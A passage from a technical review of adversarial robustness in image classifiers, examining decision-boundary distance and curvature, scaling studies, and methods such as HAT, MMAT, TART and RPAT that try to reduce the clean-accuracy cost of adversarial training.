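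A larger training radius does not move the boundary away from every image. The network that Ding and colleagues trained at ℓ∞ 16/255 was more robust to large perturbations than the one trained at 8/255, but less robust to small ones. Clean accuracy also falls. The network whose training radius rose gradually to 24/255 scored about 27 points lower on clean images than the one trained at 8/255, and it was less robust at 8/255.

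The distance between images of different classes limits how far the boundary can move away from them. If two such images are a distance D apart and the network classifies both correctly, the boundary must cross the line segment between them, so at least one image is within D/2 of the boundary. An adversarial perturbation can also turn an image into one that no longer shows its original class, even if the dataset contains no such image.

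Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this already happens at ℓ∞ 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their best CIFAR-10 network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it misclassified without any perturbation. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the perturbed versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

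There were only three raters, all from the team, so the sample is small and not very independent, and CIFAR-10 images are hard to read even without perturbations. But the finding is plausible, because a robust network's gradients tend to show features that people recognise. The finding means that a network with a margin above 8/255 on every test image would be wrong about some perturbed images. Preliminary results from the same study suggest that training attacks can produce invalid images too. If so, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' explanation for digits, that large perturbations teach the network wrong labels, would also apply to some photographs.

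The quadratic approximation gives a rough prediction for curvature. Suppose the slope at an image is zero and the loss has to rise by c to reach the boundary. The loss then stays below that level out to a distance ε only if the largest eigenvalue ν satisfies

ν < 2c/ε²

With c = log 2, the limit on the curvature ν is about 22 for an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 5.5 for 0.5 and 1.4 for 1. Doubling the radius cuts the limit to a quarter, and any nonzero slope lowers it further.

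Published curvature measurements can't isolate the effect of training radius, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Srinivas and colleagues used an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned on DeepFool examples, which have no fixed radius. A proper test would require training otherwise identical networks at several radii and measuring them all at the same distance from the image. Measuring each network's local linearity error γ at its own training radius ε would be misleading, because γ grows with ε² even when the curvature stays the same.

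### From MNIST to ImageNet

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* repeats its CIFAR-10 measurements on 500 MNIST test images. The standard and robust MNIST networks both have 98.6% clean accuracy. The table compares the first and fifth perpendicular directions that the search finds.

| Network | ℓ2 length | Accuracy, first direction | Accuracy, fifth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.9% | 7.6% |
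| Standard, MNIST | 2 | 1.8% | 83.5% |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Robust, MNIST | 4 | 0.6% | 65.8% |

Adversarial training increased the boundary distance on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the distances are much longer on MNIST. A perturbation of length 2 does as much damage to the standard MNIST network as one of length 0.25 does to the standard CIFAR-10 network. The robust network's median distance is between 2 and 4 on MNIST and between 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10.

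The MNIST networks also have fewer directions in which the boundary is close. On CIFAR-10 the boundary is nearly as close in the fifth direction as in the first, while on MNIST it is much farther away in the fifth. This difference may be due as much to the images as to the networks. A black pixel can only become lighter and a white one only darker, and the search accepts only perturbations that stay within the valid range. The search found 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image but fewer than 30 for over 95% of the MNIST images. In 90% of the random directions sampled from the six-dimensional subspaces around MNIST images, the standard network's boundary lay outside the valid range.

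Boundary curvature was lower overall on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the robust network's boundary curved more in the adversarial directions on MNIST, where it is typically at least twice as far from the image. A more distant boundary is therefore not always flatter when datasets are compared. The difference in these directions is even greater relative to distance, because the same curvature would make the MNIST boundary bend at least twice as much over the distance from image to boundary.

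ℓ2 distances are hard to compare between datasets with different image sizes. Enlarging a 32 by 32 picture to 224 by 224 by repeating pixels turns each value into 49 copies. The same visible change then has seven times the ℓ2 length but an unchanged ℓ∞ size. The usual ImageNet limit of ℓ∞ 4/255 is half the CIFAR-10 limit, yet it allows an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, compared with 1.74. Dividing ℓ2 distances by the square root of the number of values removes this effect. It does not explain the MNIST result, because MNIST images have only 784 values, so the correction makes their distances look even longer.

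For ImageNet, the Hessian norms that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured are good evidence that adversarial training flattens the loss, but the evidence on boundary distance is less direct.

Salvatore and colleagues generated images from noise to sample the region of inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They used the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, to estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's regions filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, the most robust networks' regions filled about 250, and real images of one class filled about ten. Across 18 networks, more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions that were farther from the noise. The same trends appeared on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50's regions filled over 130,000 of 150,528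 dimensions.

Salvatore and colleagues' study is the broadest geometric comparison of robust networks, but it does not measure boundary distance. They report that distance from noise is a good proxy for distance from real images, so the confidence threshold is a bigger problem. Their robust networks were typically only 60–70% confident on correctly classified test images, while standard networks often reached 95%. A region that requires 90% confidence will be farther away for a less confident network even if the decision boundary is in the same place. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would help to separate the effect of lower confidence from that of a more distant boundary.

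Accuracy measurements are available for far more networks. The table gives averages from Bunzel's comparison of models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and limit | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 93.8% |
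| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 77.9% |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size and perturbation limit as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. Its networks keep 48% of their clean accuracy under attack, compared with 61% for CIFAR-10. In all four groups, the ten most robust networks have above-average clean accuracy. Better networks and more data seem to raise both clean and robust accuracy, although increasing the training radius alone lowers clean accuracy.

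### Larger networks and more data

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs larger networks, because a boundary that stays some distance from every image may have to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Their smallest MNIST networks learned to recognise digits with standard training, but with PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, making a ResNet's layers ten times wider raised the robust model's clean accuracy by about eight points, but its accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 by only two, to 45.8%. The later finding that robust boundaries are flatter is consistent with the argument, since a boundary can be nearly flat close to each image and still have a complicated overall shape.

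*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* compares a ResNet-50 with a much larger WideResNet-70-16. With standard training, the two networks had almost the same boundary distances. With adversarial training, the WideResNet's distances were larger, as expected from its higher robust accuracy. Both differences were small compared with the difference between standard and robust networks. Adversarial training changed the mix of nearby classes less consistently in the WideResNet, where the entropy rose for six of the ten classes, compared with eight in the ResNet-50. For cats, the entropy fell slightly in the WideResNet, from 1.53 to 1.41, but rose clearly in the ResNet-50.

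This comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the two architectures came from different research groups with different training settings. The paper suggests that those settings may matter more than the architecture. Each CIFAR-10 network was also trained only once. On MNIST, where each network was trained with five random seeds, distances varied less between seeds than between images.

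Bartoldson and colleagues varied size more systematically. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million artificially generated CIFAR-10 images, using TRADES at ℓ∞ 8/255. They then fitted the test loss with

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

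With high-quality images, it was best to use more computation by increasing network size and the number of training images at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should be about three times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, the previous best network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. With a larger budget, a WideResNet-94-16 reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has the same basic architecture and reaches 75.3% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy.

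The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. That is a long extrapolation from networks below 75%, and it depends on the chosen formula. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that people would do about equally well, averaging 90.5% on the perturbed images, assuming they would correctly label every perturbed image that the network got right. The attack targeted the network, so this figure doesn't measure how robust people are. In practice, size alone won't close the gap. They estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, around a billion times what their best network needed.

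Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, emphasize data more. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of images added about five points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Extra computation alone helped much less, and a convolutional and a fully connected network performed about equally well after long training. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but expect larger networks to help once there is far more data. This is compatible with the scaling formula, in which a larger network helps little if the data term dominates. Because these networks are robust by design, the five-point figure may not hold for adversarial training.

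*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite, but its attacks did not follow the network's gradient. Its results are therefore useful for judging general reliability but of little use for estimating the distance to the nearest boundary. The attacks were random perturbations, masks, image corruptions and changes of style. Across 36 vision models, ten times as much data lowered their success rate by 3.2% on average, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4%.

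### Combinations without measurements

No published study appears to track boundary curvature across a range of training radii or model sizes. The comparison of the two CIFAR-10 architectures comes closest, but it covers only ten images and eight directions for the larger one. No one seems to have measured boundary curvature for robust ImageNet networks, or for networks that differ only in whether they were trained in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Published results for the networks with the highest robust accuracy include clean and robust accuracy but not curvature profiles, so it is unknown whether the rise in robust accuracy from 45.8% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 came with even flatter boundaries or only with more distant ones.

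The computation required is only part of the reason. The full shape operator is impractical for ImageNet, but restricting it to ten adversarial directions takes only about ten Hessian-vector products at each boundary point, which is very little computation compared with training the network. The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues covered 233 combinations of model and dataset. Measuring distance and curvature on even a few dozen such networks would show how both depend on model size and data.

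## Whether larger margins cost clean accuracy

Adversarial training could lower clean accuracy by moving the decision boundary too far. A network is robust at radius ε around an image once the boundary is farther than ε away in every direction. Moving the boundary beyond that doesn't improve robust accuracy at ε, but it assigns more of the input space to that image's class. The network then misclassifies any unperturbed images of other classes that lie in that space.

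In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) examined how the boundary changes during adversarial training. They found an "unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions", and they attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this increase.

The claim is about directional margins, not the shortest distance to the boundary. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) defines an adversarial direction as the direction of a perturbation that PGD finds. Its margin also counts a boundary on the side facing away from the attack.

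A comparison of two networks' margins has to use the same direction for both, and even then we should expect some increase. A standard network's boundary is unusually close in its adversarial directions, so almost any retraining would lengthen the margin there. Showing that the new margin is excessive requires comparing it with ε, not with the old margin.

### Two rings and a useful height

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy example from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. Each class forms a noisy circle in three dimensions. The circles are concentric and parallel to the x₁x₂ plane, and the classes can also be told apart by their height, x₃. With standard training, a network with one hidden layer reached 100% clean and 56% robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 77% but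 lowered clean accuracy to 92%, and the margin in the x₃ direction became unlimited.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Each point has a distance ρ from the central axis and a height h. The inner ring has an average ρ of 1 and lies at height 0, and the outer ring has an average ρ of 2 and lies at height 0.4. Noise affects only ρ, and it moves a few points from each ring across ρ = 1.5. An attack may change ρ and h by up to 0.3 each.

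| Boundary | Clean errors | Points that resist the attack | Upward margin of a typical inner point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal plane at h = 0.2 | None | None | 0.2 |
| Vertical cylinder at ρ = 1.5 | Points that noise carried across 1.5 | Inner points with ρ < 1.2, outer points with ρ > 1.8 | Unlimited |
| Stepped surface | None | The same as for the cylinder | 0.3 |

The plane separates the rings perfectly, but the attack can lift or lower any point across it. The cylinder is the same at every height, so no vertical move crosses it. It resists the attack well but misclassifies the noisy points.

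The stepped surface assigns everything above height 0.3 to the outer ring and everything below 0.1 to the inner ring, and uses the cylinder only in between. An inner point that starts at height 0 cannot rise above 0.3, and an outer point that starts at 0.4 cannot sink below 0.1. The steps therefore make no additional point vulnerable, and they correct every clean error. The vertical margin beyond 0.3 had reduced accuracy without improving robustness.

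Adversarial training does little to favor the stepped surface over the cylinder. It evaluates a network only on perturbed points, and both surfaces misclassify the same points under attack.

The cylinder example is the best argument that larger margins lower accuracy, but it fits another explanation equally well. The cylinder's vertical margin is unlimited because the network has stopped using height. Accuracy may have fallen because height was a useful feature, with the long margin only a by-product.

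### Extra examples with chosen labels

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a term to the TRADES loss (*Improving Adversarial Robustness*). With the published CIFAR-10 settings, it works as follows.

1. It trains a ResNet-18 on clean images for 50 epochs. This standard network will only supply labels.
2. For each image x, it searches for a perturbation r within the radius, as TRADES does.
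3. It doubles the perturbation to get a helper example, x + 2r, and labels it with the class ỹ that the standard network predicts at x + r. This is usually a wrong class for the original image.
4. It updates the weights of the robust network to lower L(x, y) + 2.5·D + 0.5·L(x + 2r, ỹ), where D measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between x and x + r.

The D term keeps the prediction the same from x to x + r, while the helper term rewards a different prediction at x + 2r. Together they favour a boundary between x + r and x + 2r, so a training radius of 8/255 gives a margin of roughly 8/255 to 16/255 in the direction of r.

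*Helper-based Adversarial Training* (HAT), the code release by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, lists 84.90% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 49.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. With a radius of 12/255 for both training and testing, the figures are 79.30% and 33.47%. Even with HAT, clean accuracy is 5.6 points lower at the larger radius, which suggests that necessary margin, as well as excess margin, reduces clean accuracy.

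Liang and colleagues retrained HAT alongside other methods. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a PreAct ResNet-18 on SVHN. All attacks have an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. MMAT is Liang and colleagues' own method, and LBGAT guides adversarial training with the class scores of a network trained on clean data.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 FGSM | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | SVHN clean | SVHN AutoAttack |
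|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.50% | 57.34% | 47.67% | 92.47% | 50.12% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 56.72% | 48.33% | 91.25% | 53.44% |
| LBGAT | 85.28% | 56.75% | 47.29% | 92.75% | 52.02% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 61.10% | 47.28% | 92.88% | 51.06% |
| MMAT | 85.32% | 59.78% | 48.49% | 93.45% | 52.13% |

Compared with PGD training on CIFAR-10, HAT gained 2.5 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Compared with TRADES, which it builds on, it gained 4.4 points and lost 1.1. The phrase "without compromising robustness" in the HAT paper's abstract slightly overstates these results. On SVHN, HAT beat PGD training on both measures, but its robust accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of TRADES. Liang and colleagues picked the version of each network with the best robust accuracy on the test set, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

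HAT also has the widest gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at 13.8 points, compared with 9.7 for PGD training. A wider gap usually means a less linear loss, though AutoAttack differs from FGSM in other ways too. A less linear loss would make sense here, because the loss has to bend to stay low up to x + r and then rise between x + r and x + 2r.

### Does the gain confirm the diagnosis?

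HAT's gain in clean accuracy does not show that large margins were lowering it, because the gain might have another cause. HAT's helper labels come from a network with much higher clean accuracy, so they carry information about where a more accurate network puts its boundary, and that information could explain the gain.

LBGAT is a rough control for HAT because it also learns from a network trained on clean data, but it adds no examples beyond the attack radius and does not try to cap the margin. On CIFAR-10 it matches HAT's robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is only 0.7 points lower. Most of HAT's gain over PGD training could therefore come from learning from the standard network. LBGAT might also shorten the margins indirectly, since matching a standard network's scores may move the boundary back towards that network's boundary. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring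 the directional margins of the HAT and LBGAT networks and checking whether the gain in accuracy accompanies shorter margins.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 had 94.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 11 points more than the PGD-trained one in the table. HAT recovers about a fifth of that gap. Even if all of HAT's gain comes from removing excess margin, most of the loss remains, either because HAT leaves much of the excess in place or because the rest of the loss has other causes.

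### A different radius for each image

Liang and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to using the same training radius for every image. A perturbation of 8/255 may be harmless for an image far from the boundary but move an image near the boundary deep into another class, where it mixes with that class's unperturbed images. Their moderate-margin adversarial training (MMAT) therefore gives each image its own radius.

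In its original form, the method uses DeepFool to measure margins in a network already adversarially trained at 8/255. Misclassified images get a radius of zero. Among correctly classified images, the 40% closest to the boundary get the largest margin in their group as their radius, the next 30% get their group's average margin, and the farthest 30% get their group's smallest margin. To save computation, the experiments instead sort images by their highest class score and use radii of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255.

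MMAT gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points of robust accuracy over PGD training on CIFAR-10. But it also adds a loss term that penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class, and it trains the network to match the clean-image scores of a teacher that was adversarially trained at only 6/255.

The method's own ablations make the per-image radius look less important for the images near the boundary. Changing their radius while keeping the rest of the method the same had little effect:

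| Radius for images near the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 85.15% | 55.16% |
| 5/255 | 85.32% | 55.58% |
| 7/255 | 84.77% | 55.69% |

Cutting the radius by more than half recovered only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, so oversized perturbations of these images were probably not a major cause of the accuracy loss. Robust accuracy also changed little, from 55.69% with a radius of 7/255 to 55.16% with 3/255. It therefore seems safe to perturb these images less, but the gain in clean accuracy may be small.

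Assigning more images to the small-radius group had a much larger effect. When Liang and colleagues raised the threshold score from 2 to 4, so that more images counted as near the boundary, clean accuracy rose from 85.32% to 87.71% and robust accuracy under PGD fell from 55.58% to 52.13%. Weaker training perturbations in general would probably produce this familiar trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

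The measured margins also fit the theory poorly. On 10,000 training images, the MMAT network had fewer small margins and more large ones than the PGD-trained network, yet its clean accuracy was higher. TRADES had the fewest small margins and the most large ones, and its clean accuracy was among the lowest. These margins are DeepFool estimates of the shortest distance to the boundary, so the PGD-trained network could still have excess margin in other directions. But they rule out a simple rule that larger margins mean lower clean accuracy.

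### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

Yi and colleagues locate the excess margin in directions that lead away from the data manifold, the surface near which natural images are assumed to lie. Their method, tangent direction guided adversarial training (TART), has four steps.

1. Before training, an autoencoder compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers. The method varies each number in turn, decodes the results, and takes the main direction in which the picture changes. The 128 directions together approximate the manifold's tangent space at that image.
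2. During training, PGD perturbs every image in a batch at the full radius.
3. The method projects each perturbation onto the tangent space and measures the length of the projection, called the tangential component.
4. The half of the batch with the larger tangential components stays perturbed. The other half goes back to the clean images.

On the two rings, TART raised clean accuracy from 92% to 96%, recovering half the lost accuracy, and raised robust accuracy from 77% to 79%. The margin in the x₃ direction became finite. These results are consistent with the argument that the unlimited margin in that direction was unnecessary.

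On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-32-10 had 90.7% clean accuracy with standard training, 81.5% with PGD training and 83.5% with TART. TART recovered about a fifth of the clean accuracy lost with PGD training, the same share as HAT. It also raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 from 35.9% to 36.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, with a radius of 0.01, TART raised clean accuracy from 49.9% to 53.2% and barely changed robust accuracy.

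However, half of TART's training images are clean, which alone could raise clean accuracy. When the method perturbed the top 75% of each batch instead of the top 50%, clean accuracy was 82.1%, between the results for 50% and 100%. Perturbing a random half of each batch would be the obvious control, but Yi and colleagues don't report this test on CIFAR-10.

A stricter control used artificial data, for which the tangent space could be computed exactly. The points lay on a hemisphere embedded in 100 to 400 dimensions, and regions of the hemisphere served as classes. TART perturbed the quarter of the points whose perturbations had the largest tangential components and left the quarter with the smallest unperturbed. A reversed version did the opposite, so both used equal numbers of clean and perturbed points. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting. With 100 dimensions, four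 classes and a radius of 0.03, for example, it had 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version. The direction of the perturbations clearly matters in this experiment, which is better evidence for the idea behind TART than the CIFAR-10 gains.

It is less clear that the same distinction works for photographs. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, the angle between adversarial perturbations and the estimated tangent space averaged 74 degrees. A random direction makes an angle of about 78 degrees with a 128-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. If the estimated tangent space also had 128 dimensions here, the average perturbation was hardly closer to it than a random direction would be, although individual angles ranged from 57 to 81 degrees. The remedy may also help a stronger baseline less. Yi and colleagues trained without the usual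 random crops and flips, which would have changed the stored tangent spaces, and their PGD baseline was about 15 points less robust than the smaller ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

TART's theory adds little. It bounds the difference between a classifier's error on clean data and its error on training data by four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If clean images lie exactly on a thin surface and perturbed images lie off it, the distance is 1 no matter how small the perturbations are. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because the difference in error cannot exceed 1.

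### The smallest margin and the average margin

Another version of the argument concerns how a network distributes margin among images. If misclassified images are given negative margins, a network classifies every training image correctly only when its smallest margin is positive. Robustness to a perturbation of useful size depends on how many images have large margins, which the average margin reflects better than the smallest. Standard training may raise the smallest margin but lower the average.

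Suppose each image has two features. The first is +0.1 for every image of one class and −0.1 for every image of the other. The second is +1 or −1 and matches the class for 95% of images. A boundary that uses only the first feature classifies every image correctly, with a margin of 0.1. A boundary that uses only the second misclassifies 5% of images but has an average margin of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, counting the margins of misclassified images as negative. A straight boundary that combines the features and classifies every image correctly has an average margin below 0.19, so raising accuracy from 95% to 100% reduces the average margin by about four fifths.

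The Fashion-MNIST measurements by Mickisch and colleagues fit this description, since the standard network's average boundary distance fell while its test error was still improving. *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers* (Olfat and Aswani, 2018) derives a generalization bound with a trade-off between maximizing the margin and the average margin. The bound only limits how large the error can be, so the error itself may not show this trade-off.

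This account and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's predict different effects from trimming long margins. If some images can have long margins only at the expense of others, trimming them should reduce robustness, but if the long margins are excessive, trimming them should not reduce it. HAT's small loss of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TART's small gain are too close to zero to support either account.

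### Flat near the images, winding between them

Many researchers attribute the accuracy loss to complexity. They argue that a robust boundary has to wind around more obstacles, so it is harder to learn and generalizes less well. This can be compatible with the finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary, because curvature and overall complexity are different properties. The curve y = 0.01 sin(100x) has a maximum curvature of 100, but it stays within 0.01 of a straight line. The curve y = 5 sin(0.5x) has a maximum curvature of only 1.25, but it swings 5 units to either side, so no straight line fits it closely. Adversarial training could remove small, sharp ripples near the images and add wide bends between them.

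Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, looked for a perturbation length that makes such bends unavoidable. They take a training image and its d nearest neighbours from another class, where d is the number of input dimensions. A flat boundary can separate one point from d others, except in degenerate arrangements. But if the image is moved to the nearest point of the neighbours' convex hull (the set of all their weighted averages) and keeps its label, no flat boundary can separate it from them, because a flat boundary with all the neighbours on one side has their averages on that side too. Robustness to a perturbation of that length therefore requires a bent boundary.

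The shortest such distance in the dataset is R*. The more common estimate of how robust a perfect classifier could be is 0.5R, half the shortest distance between two images of different classes.

| Dataset | 0.5R | R* |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, R* is less than half of 0.5R, so the boundary has to bend well before the perturbed versions of two classes would meet. The method does not find this on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, so it cannot determine whether robust boundaries there must be more complex. This is consistent with the negligible loss of clean accuracy on MNIST, but the loss could equally be small because the task is easy.

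For CIFAR-10, R* is slightly above the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so the argument does not show that training at that limit needs a more complex boundary. The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations three times as long as R*, but it excludes the specific perturbation that matters, the one that leads to the convex hull, if that perturbation changes any pixel by more than 8/255. R* is also only a distance beyond which one small group of points provably needs bends in the boundary, and the whole dataset may need more bends at shorter distances.

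To test real networks, Kienitz and colleagues took thirteen published robust models and retrained the same architectures on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then recorded the predictions at the 132 points reached by moving a training image less than 0.5R to the convex hull. In the four pairs of networks in their main results, the robust network gave 79–94% of these points the same label as the original image, and the standard network gave 50–62% the same label. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

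This result is compatible with a winding boundary but hardly demonstrates one. A robust network should keep its label at these points simply because its boundary lies farther away. The result is evidence of a bend only if we also know that the network classifies the surrounding neighbours correctly, which robust networks do less reliably. The 132 points are also a tiny sample out of 450,000 combinations of image and rival class.

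The appearance of these points may matter more for clean accuracy than the shape of the boundary around them. Most are blurred images with no recognisable object, so training on them with the original label amounts to training on label noise. When Kienitz and colleagues added over 26,000 similar points to the CIFAR-10 training set with the original labels, test accuracy fell, but it rose when they gave the same points the neighbours' labels. This is the most direct evidence here that extending an image's class too far around it lowers clean accuracy. It is not conclusive, because on SVHN both kinds of label lowered test accuracy.

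The two rings also give a reason to doubt that complexity is to blame. The stepped surface is the most complicated of the three boundaries, and it is the one that combines perfect clean accuracy with the cylinder's robustness. The cylinder loses accuracy because it is too simple. If real networks resemble this example, robust networks do worse on clean images because they don't learn a complicated enough boundary, and the larger networks that Mądry and colleagues recommended should help.

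### The images that attacks still fool

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, question the assumption in most of these accounts that robust networks fail on some perturbed images because they have not learned them well enough. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images and measured the mean squared difference between a ResNet-18's class scores before and after. With standard training and random perturbations, the scores changed more on images the network misclassified after the perturbation than on those it classified correctly. With PGD training and a 20-step PGD attack, the scores changed less on the misclassified images.

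Wang and Liu infer that adversarial training makes the scores too stable on the failed images, so that the perturbation acts as noise and does not push the boundary to a suitable place. A more ordinary explanation is that these images may contain little evidence for any class, so both the initial gap between their scores and the change under attack are small. The attack can still succeed, because success depends on the change relative to the gap. An attack that reduces a gap of 1 by 2 succeeds, while one that reduces a gap of 6 by 4 fails, although the second change is twice as large.

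The failed group also includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, so an attack does not need to change their scores. These images make up about a third of the group, going by the accuracies that Wang and Liu report for PGD training (82.9% clean and 50.6% under attack).

Their remedy, RPAT, is informative even if the diagnosis is wrong. It adds a penalty to adversarial training that compares how much the scores z change over the first and second halves of the path from the clean image x to the perturbed image x′. If m is the midpoint, the penalty is proportional to

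‖2z(m) − z(x) − z(x′)‖²

This is zero when the scores are linear along the path, so RPAT is a local linearity penalty. It resembles the one Qin and colleagues used, but it applies to the scores instead of the loss, and only along one line.

Wang and Liu added it to four kinds of adversarial training on three datasets, with ℓ∞ perturbations, and averaged three runs of each. Clean accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations and fell by 2.5 points in the other, which was CIFAR-10 with MART, a method that gives misclassified images extra weight. The gains over plain PGD training were 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Tiny ImageNet, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack changed by +1.3, −0.1 and +0.7 points.

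Making an already robust network more linear along the attack path therefore usually does not lower clean accuracy, and may raise it a little. If the changed boundary is what lowers accuracy, its position is more likely to be the cause than its local flatness.

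## Whether the accuracy loss comes from data, generalization or features

Robust networks may lose clean accuracy for reasons other than a badly placed boundary. The classes might lie so close together that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Adversarial training might produce networks that fit their training images but generalize badly to new ones, perhaps because robustness requires more data. Or much of a standard network's accuracy might come from features that a small perturbation can erase. In each case, long margins could accompany the accuracy loss without causing it.

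### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether the classes are too close together. They call a dataset r-separated if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in ℓ∞. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

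| Dataset | Training image to training image | Test image to training image | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Two images that are more than twice the attack radius apart cannot become the same image, even if an attack perturbs both. All four datasets meet this condition, with distances of 36 times the radius on Restricted ImageNet and 3 to 7 times on the other three. Yang and colleagues left out a few faulty images, such as an SVHN picture that appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5.

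### A robust classifier built from distances

If the classes are r-separated, a simple rule is both accurate and robust. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

where dist is the distance from x to the nearest member of the class. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest fᵢ. The proof has three steps.

1. Moving x by a distance s changes its distance to any class by at most s, so each fᵢ changes by at most s/r. The function is therefore smooth, with a local Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
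2. For an image of class y, f_y is 0, and every other fᵢ is at least 2r/r = 2.
3. After a perturbation shorter than r, f_y is still below 1 and every other fᵢ is still above 1, so the prediction stays correct.

On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, so images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart. An attack of size 0.031 therefore leaves a cat image within 0.031 of the original and at least 0.181 from any image of another class.

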